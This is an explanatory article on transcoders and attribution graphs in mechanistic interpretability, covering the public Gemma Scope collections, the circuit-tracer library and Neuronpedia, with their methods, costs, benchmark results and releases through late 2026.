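# Public transcoders and the tools built on them: Gemma Scope, circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

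## What transcoders and attribution graphs are

A transcoder is a small neural network that imitates one component of a language model. Researchers train transcoders because the component itself is hard to interpret, while the transcoder consists of parts that a person can often label. For example, one part might be active on Polish surnames and another on semicolons in citations. Transcoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's output from its internal computations. By substituting transcoders for the original components, a researcher can trace how a model got from a prompt to its next word and draw the trace as a diagram called an attribution graph. Anyone has been able to download ready-made transcoders since 2024, including those in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. Two free tools, the software library circuit-tracer and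 the website Neuronpedia, use transcoders to produce attribution graphs.

### The trouble with neurons

The language models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the numbers in that list and has two halves. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

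An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, passes it through a nonlinear function (typically one that gives roughly zero unless the sum is high enough) and adds a multiple of its output vector to the stream. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

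An earlier remedy, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), takes the activations at one point in the model (the numbers computed there) and reconstructs them from a few active features out of a very large set. Many of these features are interpretable, but they don't help much with the MLP. Suppose an SAE feature before an MLP is active on Polish surnames, and a researcher wants to know how it affects another feature after the MLP. The first feature affects the second through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The researcher can measure the effect on a single prompt, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) pointed out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that it may not be the same on other prompts. On another prompt, English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, or Polish surnames might not activate it at all.

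### How a transcoder works

Their answer was to replace the MLP with something simpler to follow. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output in two steps:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the function $f$ sets most of these entries to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one vector per active feature, scaled by its activation. So every feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it contributes when active. There are far more features than numbers in the stream. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 times as many, or 24,576 features for OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 768 numbers per token.

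Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and so pushes the transcoder to use few features at a time. The constant $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token.

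An SAE has the same two equations and the same kind of penalty as a transcoder, but it is trained to reproduce its own input, so it describes a state of the model. A transcoder describes a step of computation because it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

Dunefsky and colleagues set $f$ to ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many later transcoders use JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (2024) applied to SAEs. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise gives zero, which removes weak, ambiguous activations. TopK, another common choice, keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

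The transcoders described so far are per-layer transcoders (PLTs), each trained separately for one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature takes its input at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the reconstruction of the fifth MLP's output sums contributions from features in layers one to five. CLTs take a lot of compute to train because each feature needs a decoder for every layer it contributes to. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that training a fairly small CLT on Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip.

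A skip transcoder is a modification that takes less compute. It adds a linear path, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, from input to output, so the sparse features only have to account for what a linear map can't. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) introduced it and found that it lowered reconstruction error without making the features harder to interpret.

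### A fixed weight between two features

The main attraction of transcoders is what happens when a model has one at every layer. An active feature adds its decoder vector, times its activation, to the residual stream. Later layers add to the stream without erasing what is there, so that vector is still one of the terms when the stream reaches a later transcoder. A feature in that later transcoder takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector (multiply matching entries, add the results). Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the earlier feature's share is easy to isolate:

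$$\text{contribution} = \text{activation} \times (\text{decoder vector} \cdot \text{later encoder vector})$$

In a toy residual stream with two numbers per token, suppose an earlier feature has decoder vector (1, 0.5) and a later one has encoder vector (0.8, −0.4). The weight between them is the dot product, 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6. If the earlier feature has activation 3 on some prompt, it contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the later feature. If its activation is 1, it contributes 0.6, and if it is inactive, it contributes nothing. The weight is the same on every prompt because it depends only on the trained transcoders. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, there is no such constant weight, because the slope of the MLP varies from prompt to prompt.

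"Fixed" is an approximation, because the model rescales the stream before each MLP by a factor that depends on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this factor as a constant, which they estimate from the activations. The formula also covers only the direct route at one token position. A feature can influence other positions through attention, and for those routes the researchers take the attention pattern on the prompt as given without trying to explain it.

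Even so, the fixed weights allow a kind of analysis that needs very little of the prompt. In one test on GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues picked a feature at random and tried to work out its meaning without reading any text on which it was active. They could see which features in earlier layers contributed to it. To work out what the earliest of those responded to, they took the dot product of each encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary (the vector with which the token enters the model). At the current position, the contributors were semicolon features. At earlier positions, they were features for surnames, years such as 1973, and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the feature was active on semicolons inside parenthetical citations, then read the text and found that the guess was correct.

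Ameisen and colleagues found that features which are never active together can still have large weights between them, because so many features share one stream. They call this interference, and it means that a large weight does not prove there is a working connection. When they listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. The list improved once they accounted for how often pairs of features are active together.

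### Transcoders compared with SAEs and neurons

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoders preserve a model's predictions as well as SAEs do. They trained several of each on GPT-2 small with different values of $\lambda$, replaced the real MLP's output with each one's output, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. At a given L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better. The same was true on two larger models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, where the gap appeared to widen. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, and they acknowledged that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

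They also labelled 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. That difference is too small to show that transcoder features are more interpretable, and they claimed only that the two were roughly equal.

Later comparisons have mostly favoured transcoders more strongly. Paulo and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature, then tested whether the description could be used to recognise the feature's activations. On Pythia-160M, with 32 active features per token, plain transcoders scored 85.4% on one of these tests and SAEs scored 74.6%. But plain transcoders raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23% when patched in, slightly more than the SAEs' 1.10%. Only skip transcoders, which raised it by 0.73%, beat SAEs on both measures.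 On Gemma 2 2B, skip transcoders scored 84.6% against the SAEs' 80.5%, and raised the loss by a third as much.

All of these tests are limited because nobody knows what the true features of GPT-2 or Gemma are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a five-layer model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP allowed to be active at a time. Those neurons turned out to be interpretable, so a transcoder's features can be checked against them. The transcoder's decoder vectors matched the neurons' output vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 (1 would be a perfect match in direction), against 0.465 for an SAE of the same size. This is probably the cleanest evidence for transcoders so far, though the set-up suits them, because an MLP with only 8 active neurons already has nearly the form of a transcoder,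 unlike the MLPs of ordinary language models.

Results conflict on how much transcoders improve on the model's own neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In the MLP of layer 10, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how closely six public transcoders for Gemma 3 match the real MLP's response to small changes in input. In late layers, features that closely resemble single neurons account for almost all of the match, and the transcoders do somewhat worse than the neurons themselves. If that holds generally, much of a late-layer transcoder duplicates the original neurons.

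### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph combines the contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, and the most likely next tokens. An arrow from one node to another represents a direct effect, such as the 1.8 in the example above. These effects may include ones that pass through attention, again with the attention pattern treated as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced the term, say the core logic is essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer transcoders.

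Attribution graphs also include error nodes. A transcoder never reproduces its MLP's output exactly, and an error node stands for the part it missed at a given layer and position. With these nodes included, the graph accounts exactly for the model's output on that prompt. But an error node has arrows going out and none coming in, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a bad case in which the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

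The replacement score measures how serious this problem is. It is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features and not to error nodes, so a score of 1 would mean that the features account for all of it. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues reported 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of ten million features and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) of the same total number. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint overview by five research groups on Neuronpedia, likewise found that CLTs generally beat PLTs on GPT-2, even with equal parameter counts. Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs but no better replacement scores, possibly because the linear path carries errors forward from earlier layers.

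Cross-layer transcoders also give shorter graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph reduced them all to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it is inaccurate if the model really does build up "Copenhagen" step by step.

Even a trimmed graph may have hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates, so an annotator groups features that seem to play the same role into a supernode. For a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the annotator combined the three into one supernode. These groupings are human judgements. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate them but found no method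 that met all their needs.

The best-known example is from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, a "Dallas" supernode leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". There is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes transcoders and not the model itself, these paths were only a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. To test it, the researchers replaced the active Texas features in the real model with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

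Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary. With the two papers, Anthropic shared the code for its graph viewer and guidance on training, but not the transcoders. There was also no public code for computing the graphs when Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) set out to write *circuit-tracer*.

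## The transcoders released for public use

For Gemma 2 2B, Hanna and colleagues could use transcoders that Google DeepMind had released in August 2024 as a small part of a much larger collection. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presented more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model (the names give the approximate number of parameters, in billions). The team released the collection because training a full set of SAEs is too expensive for most people outside industry; this project took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The collection included transcoders for only one model, the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which was not trained as a chatbot. The download page, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, lists their width as 16k, or 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers.

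### How Google DeepMind trained the first set

Lieberum and colleagues trained the transcoders almost exactly as they trained SAEs on MLP outputs. Both use JumpReLU, and both penalise L0 rather than total activation, which discourages active features without shrinking their activations. The differences arise because a transcoder's input and output are different vectors. An SAE can use much the same direction to detect a feature and to write it back, so SAE training starts with the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder. For transcoders, the researchers initialised the encoder separately. They also left out the SAE step of subtracting the decoder bias from the input, since a transcoder's decoder bias belongs to the output.

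Before each MLP, Gemma 2 2B rescales the residual stream to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant called the gain. The researchers folded the gains into the MLP's input weights, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and trained the transcoders on the rescaled stream without the gains. If a user loads the model without the same change, the transcoders receive the wrong inputs, so the researchers published code that loads it correctly.

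The results were disappointing. At equal L0, patching in a transcoder raised Gemma's prediction loss more than patching in an SAE trained on the same MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues offered four possible explanations:

- Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger models or newer architectures. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, in which one set of values multiplies another, and GPT-2 doesn't.
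- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- There may be a mistake in their own transcoder code or in the earlier SAE code.
- Other improvements in training may have helped SAEs more. For instance, the SAEs in the GPT-2 comparison lacked newer methods of preventing dead features, which are never active.

They did not test which was right. The fourth explanation fits with what Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledged, that they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. Model size probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Paulo and colleagues later found plain transcoders slightly worse than SAEs on Pythia-160M, which is about as small as GPT-2 small. An SAE also has the easier task, since its input is the same as the output it must reproduce. Researchers who want to trace a path through an MLP still can't simply switch to the SAEs, because they don't give fixed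 weights across it.

Gemma Scope has no transcoders for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so circuit-tracer's demonstration for that version uses the base model's transcoders. Lieberum and colleagues provide some support for this: they found that patching SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the chat version raised the loss only slightly more than patching in SAEs trained on the chat version. They did not run that test on transcoders.

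### Sets trained for circuit-tracer

Tracing a model with circuit-tracer requires transcoders for every MLP in it. Few models had them in 2024, so Hanna and colleagues trained more. They made per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and for five models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, from 0.6B to 14B. They also trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Llama 3.2 1B and two for Gemma 2 2B, all with ReLU. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced the CLTs in August 2025, so people outside the labs could try the architecture Anthropic had used.

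The smaller of the two Gemma CLTs has about 426,000 features in total, the same number as Gemma Scope's transcoders for the model. The larger has about 2.5 million, or roughly 98,000 per layer. Hanna and colleagues also list a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the library's documentation.

### What a cross-layer transcoder costs

A PLT feature has one decoder vector, while a CLT feature needs one for every layer it contributes to. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature in the first of the 26 layers therefore needs 26 decoder vectors, a feature in the second needs 25, and a feature in the last needs only one. With one feature per layer, that makes 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 vectors. With 16,384 features per layer, the totals are:

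$$\text{PLTs: } 16{,}384 \times 26 = 425{,}984 \text{ decoder vectors}$$

$$\text{CLT: } 16{,}384 \times 351 = 5{,}750{,}784 \text{ decoder vectors}$$

Each vector has 2,304 entries, the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. The PLTs therefore have about 1 billion decoder parameters and the CLT about 13 billion, five times as many as Gemma 2 2B itself. The encoders add another billion in either case. The 2.5-million-feature CLT has about 80 billion decoder parameters, or 160 GB at 16 bits each. That is why circuit-tracer can load just the decoder vectors that a prompt requires.

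Training takes even more memory. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that training generally became unstable unless these had 32-bit precision. For 13 billion parameters, the averages alone take up about 106 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100. A researcher can also train PLTs one layer at a time, whereas all the layers of a CLT have to train together. That requires activations from every layer, which for a 1B Llama model fill more than 130 TB per billion tokens, so most researchers keep a small buffer and refill it during training.

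The average cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature has more decoder vectors in deeper models, with 13.5 in a 26-layer model and 31.5 in a 62-layer model such as Gemma 3 27B.

### Whether the cost is worth it

In the GPT-2 comparison that favored CLTs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained each transcoder on 100 million tokens and measured replacement scores on 260 prompts. They gave the PLTs four times as many features as the CLTs to keep the parameter counts roughly equal. The CLTs' advantage held when at most a few hundred features were active per token, the range that matters for readable graphs. But the researchers noted that the PLTs were not dramatically worse, so PLTs look like a reasonable choice where a CLT would require too much compute. The gap might be different after longer training, since these runs were short compared with those in Gemma Scope, where even the smallest SAEs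 were trained on 4 billion tokens.

The choice of activation function mattered less. JumpReLU did best in CLTs but needed careful tuning, and Lindsey and colleagues considered ReLU and TopK reasonable alternatives. Annotators want small graphs, which can be produced by training a sparser transcoder or by removing the less influential nodes afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues found that combining the two worked best, with the transcoder's L0 about five to ten times higher than the level wanted in the final graph.

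On GPT-2, skip connections improved the reconstruction error but not the replacement score. They had looked like a substitute for cross-layer decoders that would need less compute, because once a feature has written its vector to the residual stream, the linear path at each later layer passes some of that vector on to the later output, much as an extra decoder would. But the path also carries the errors of earlier transcoders. Anything the path gets right improves the reconstruction error, while only what came from earlier features counts towards the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections gave some advantage overall, though less than a CLT did.

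In another experiment, the researchers trained a set of skip PLTs for GPT-2 a little further so that replacing all the MLPs with transcoders at once would change the model's predictions less. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
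| Unexplained variance in the MLP outputs (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The predictions became much closer to the original model's, but slightly less of the influence in the graphs traced back to the input tokens. One difference between the tests is that the KL test leaves out the error nodes, so each transcoder receives inputs that earlier transcoders have already distorted, whereas an attribution graph adds the errors back in, so each transcoder receives the model's real activations. Good performance on the KL test therefore doesn't guarantee good performance in a graph. The researchers thought a different balance between the two training goals might have avoided the drop.

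So it is risky to choose between designs by reconstruction error, or even by how well the patched model predicts text. Between a plain transcoder and a skip transcoder, the one with the lower error may give the less complete graph. Reconstruction error is more useful for comparing transcoders of the same design, where Lindsey and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with the replacement score. For making graphs, it is better to compare replacement scores on prompts like the ones to be studied.

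### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released a second collection in December 2025, after its interpretability team had made basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team had tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differ from the training examples. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, worked better and needed little compute. That result is about SAEs used for classification and doesn't show whether transcoders are useful for tracing circuits.

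Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the change of priorities and says the team still hoped the collection would be useful to the community. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) add in *Gemma Scope 2* that the quality of outside research with the first collection had encouraged them. They were now more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange model behaviour than in new SAE architectures.

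The new collection covers Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270M to 27B, in both base and chat versions. Every layer of all ten models has transcoders with and without skip connections, at widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and with low and high L0. CLTs are available only for the 270M and 1B models. According to Google DeepMind's blog post *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

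McDougall and colleagues kept most of the original training method but changed the sparsity penalty. In the first collection, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty and then saw what L0 resulted. In the second, they set a target $L_0^\star$ and penalised the squared distance from it:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\|z\|_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active features. Training now pushes L0 up when it is below the target as well as down when it is above. A second penalty applies to features that are active very often, which were a problem in the first collection. In SAEs, an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every feature active more than 10% of the time. The researchers found that rarer features tended to be slightly easier to interpret, at least when a language model did the interpreting.

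The researchers also used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the feature list to give a usable reconstruction without the rest. This encourages the early features to be general and reduces feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. For the chat models, they started from the base-model versions and trained them further on Gemma's own replies to real users' prompts.

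To make training the CLTs practical, the researchers built them from trained single-layer models. Joining these models directly produced many duplicate features, because different layers often had features for the same concept. So the researchers selected features layer by layer, from first to last, and each time they selected one, they excluded the later features most similar to it. They began training with a high target L0 and lowered it over 50,000 steps. Specialised code that skips inactive features made the compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The parameter count still grows with the square, so they had to split the decoders across many chips.

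There is little evidence on how well the new transcoders work for circuit analysis. Skip connections reduced reconstruction error in both single-layer transcoders and CLTs, but the GPT-2 experiments show that lower reconstruction error is not enough to make a transcoder good for this work. McDougall and colleagues also compared graphs, but they illustrate the result with a single prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", on the 1B chat model. CLTs needed fewer features than single-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence, and skip connections helped both. This comparison measures how compact a graph is, not how much of the influence comes from error nodes. Google DeepMind nevertheless calls skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for attribution graphs. It also suggests the 16,000-feature width for larger models, because graphs with the wider transcoders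 can take a lot of computation.

### What is available in late 2026

Several other groups have released transcoders. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, trained a set for Llama 3.1 8B in 2024. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced support for two more sets in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. One, a TopK set from Meta for Llama 3 8B Instruct, works with circuit-tracer. The other, an OpenMOSS set for Qwen3 1.7B, comes with a similar replacement for attention. The company Bluelight AI has also released CLTs for Qwen3, which Hansen reports are compatible with circuit-tracer.

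| Model | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Google DeepMind | circuit-tracer project (two sizes) |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | Google DeepMind | none in Gemma Scope 2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | circuit-tracer project | circuit-tracer project |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Meta | none listed by circuit-tracer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenMOSS | none listed by circuit-tracer |
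| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | circuit-tracer project; OpenMOSS (1.7B) | Bluelight AI (some sizes) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none listed by circuit-tracer | circuit-tracer project |

The most recent sets accompany individual papers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, came with the TopK transcoders trained for its experiments. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, from the same month, came with newly trained transcoders from a study of seven models in the Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Mistral and Granite families. Public transcoders already existed for the study's three Qwen3 models.

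Most of these sets have permissive licences, but the licensing of some is unclear. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used the circuit-tracer project's CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with their author's permission, whereas it could cite a standard licence for other sets.

Transcoders for new models also come out later than SAEs. By October 2026, Neuronpedia listed SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 but no transcoders for either, so most work with attribution graphs still uses models from 2024 and 2025.

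## How circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia build and test a graph

Anthropic released circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library in the company's fellowship programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, connected the library to the website. The library became part of Decode Research in February 2026, but Hanna still works on it, and Neuronpedia thanked him in July for keeping it up to date.

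Hanna and colleagues wrote the library because the existing tools each covered only part of the work. Several could train SAEs or transcoders, but only one could find circuits, and it required a dataset of prompts and a measure of success. With circuit-tracer, a user needs a single prompt, a supported model and transcoders for it. Decode Research's *Releases* gives the main changes since the first version:

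| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.0 | August 2025 | CLTs; loading only the weights in use; text generation during an intervention |
| 0.3.0 | 8 January 2026 | Gemma Scope 2; a second, slower engine for models that the first doesn't cover |
| 0.3.1 | 14 January 2026 | Corrected error nodes for skip transcoders |
| 0.4.0 | 23 February 2026 | Tracing back from any chosen token or direction |
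| 0.5.0 | 18 April 2026 | TopK transcoders; features stored on the user's own computer |

### Computing the direct effects

Suppose a user gives Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The library runs the model on the prompt, then replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus an error term, which it treats as a constant. Without error terms, small mistakes add up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in their 18-layer model with its largest CLT and no error terms, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the model was wrong or very confident. With the error terms added, the output matches the original model's exactly.

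Two other parts of the model are still nonlinear: the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, and the factors that rescale the stream. The library freezes both at their values on the prompt. Everything between one feature's output and a later feature's input is then addition and multiplication by constants. So a feature's pre-activation (its value before the function $f$) is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, apart from constant bias terms. The contribution from feature $s$ to feature $t$, which becomes the arrow between them, is:

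$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; d_s^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_s$ is its decoder vector and $e_t$ is the later feature's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{s \to t}$ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads, including any route through attention to another position. If the only route is directly along the residual stream, $J_{s \to t}$ only rescales the vector, which leaves the dot product from the two-number example. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its arrow's weight is the sum of one such term for each layer it writes to before $t$.

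A graph can have millions of arrows, too many to compute one at a time. The library uses a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. It starts at one target node and works back through the layers. Because the frozen model is linear, the gradient at each earlier point is exactly $J_{s \to t}\,e_t$, so one backward pass gives every arrow into that target. An older method reran the model once for each feature, with that feature switched off. Gradient methods on the unfrozen model are faster than that, but they only give estimates.

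The arrows are exact only for the frozen model. If a feature's activation changed a lot, the real model's attention patterns might change too, and the arrows would no longer be correct.

By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. It also traces back from at most 7,500 features, in batches of 256, according to the documentation by Hanna and colleagues. The cap is needed because longer prompts have more active features, and the table of effects grows with the square of the number of features. A table for 7,500 features has about 56 million entries. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, explains that the program chooses the features by periodically recomputing which nodes most influence the output. Since version 0.4.0, a user can also trace back from the difference between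 two tokens, for instance to find out why the model preferred "Austin" to "Texas".

Memory is the other constraint, since a set of transcoders is often much larger than its model. The library keeps the decoders on disk and loads parts of them as needed, so the total memory required is close to the model's own. Gemma 2 2B fits on a graphics card with 15 GB of memory, which Google Colab offers for free. For larger models, Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB, and they tested models of up to 14 billion parameters.

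### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the attention patterns are constants, a graph shows what information attention moved but not why the model moved it. In the graph for the acronym prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, the word "National" had almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended, which their method can't detect. This is a serious gap for any behaviour that depends on picking out the right earlier word.

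An attention score is the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from an earlier one. Both vectors are approximately sums over features, so the score splits into one term for each pair of features, one from each position. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used these interactions to explain attention patterns and added the results to attribution graphs.

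OpenMOSS replaced the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Its replacement for attention, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), consists of many small attention heads, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders on a two-layer model. The resulting graph clearly showed how the model repeats a sequence it has seen before, but the model was too limited for anything more interesting.

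Neuronpedia has offered OpenMOSS's graphs for a larger model, Qwen3 1.7B, since April 2026. Lin and colleagues explain that triangles in these graphs stand for attention features and circles for transcoder features. When a user selects a triangle, the site lists the pairs of features that contributed most to the attention score, so the user can see why the model attended from one position to another. For most other models, Neuronpedia's graphs still hold attention fixed and don't show what produced it.

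### Influence and pruning

The full graph for even a short prompt is too large to read, so the library removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. To rank them, it needs a measure that adds up influence along all paths, because a feature may act mainly through other features and have only a weak direct arrow to the output.

To get one, the library takes the absolute value of every arrow and divides it by the total for all arrows into the same target. Each target's incoming arrows then sum to 1. If $A$ now denotes the matrix of these shares, $A^2$ contains the two-step paths, $A^3$ the three-step paths, and so on. Ameisen and colleagues define the total influence of each node on each other node as the sum over paths of every length:

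$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In a made-up example, "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a feature for saying a capital city and 40% from a Texas feature, and the capital-city feature gets half of its input from the Texas feature. The Texas feature's influence on "Austin" is 0.4 directly plus 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) through the capital-city feature, or 0.7 in total. The capital-city feature has a stronger direct arrow to "Austin" but less total influence, at 0.6.

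The library then ranks the nodes by influence on the output and keeps the fewest top nodes whose shares of the total add up to at least a threshold, 0.8 by default. If four nodes have shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, the first two add up to only 0.75, so the library keeps three. It does the same for arrows with a threshold of 0.98. Ameisen and colleagues found that their default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. Users who want a smaller graph can lower the threshold. The Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues share uses 0.6, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses values as low as 0.4 for some of its automated annotation.

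Because of the absolute values, a feature that pushes strongly against the model's answer counts as much as one that pushes equally strongly for it. A reader therefore has to check the signs of the arrows before concluding that a prominent feature helped produce the answer.

### Influence from error nodes

The same influence calculation gives the replacement score. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes. That share varies by prompt, so it is worth checking the score before relying on a graph.

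Better training helps a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets one limit on active features across all the layers of a CLT, so that a layer can use more of them on tokens where it needs them. At 360 active features per token, the replacement score was 0.04 higher than when each layer had a fixed number. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the error entirely by tracing circuits through the MLP's own neurons, which reproduce its output exactly, but the researcher then has to interpret neurons rather than features.

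A bug also made some error nodes, and the arrows out of them, larger than they should have been. Before version 0.3.1, the library left out the linear path when it computed the errors of skip transcoders, so whatever that path had reconstructed correctly counted as error. According to Decode Research, the bug would have affected graphs made with skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. Support for the Gemma 3 transcoders was only six days old at the time, but Llama graphs from 2025 may be affected, and any still in use are worth regenerating.

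### Reading and labelling the graph

The library displays the pruned graph in a browser, using the interface Anthropic built for its own papers. When a user clicks on a node, the interface lists the nodes that contribute most to it and the ones it contributes to. For a feature, it also shows the texts on which the feature was most active and the tokens it makes more or less likely. The user labels the feature based on this information, pins nodes to a separate pane if they seem important, and groups similar ones into supernodes.

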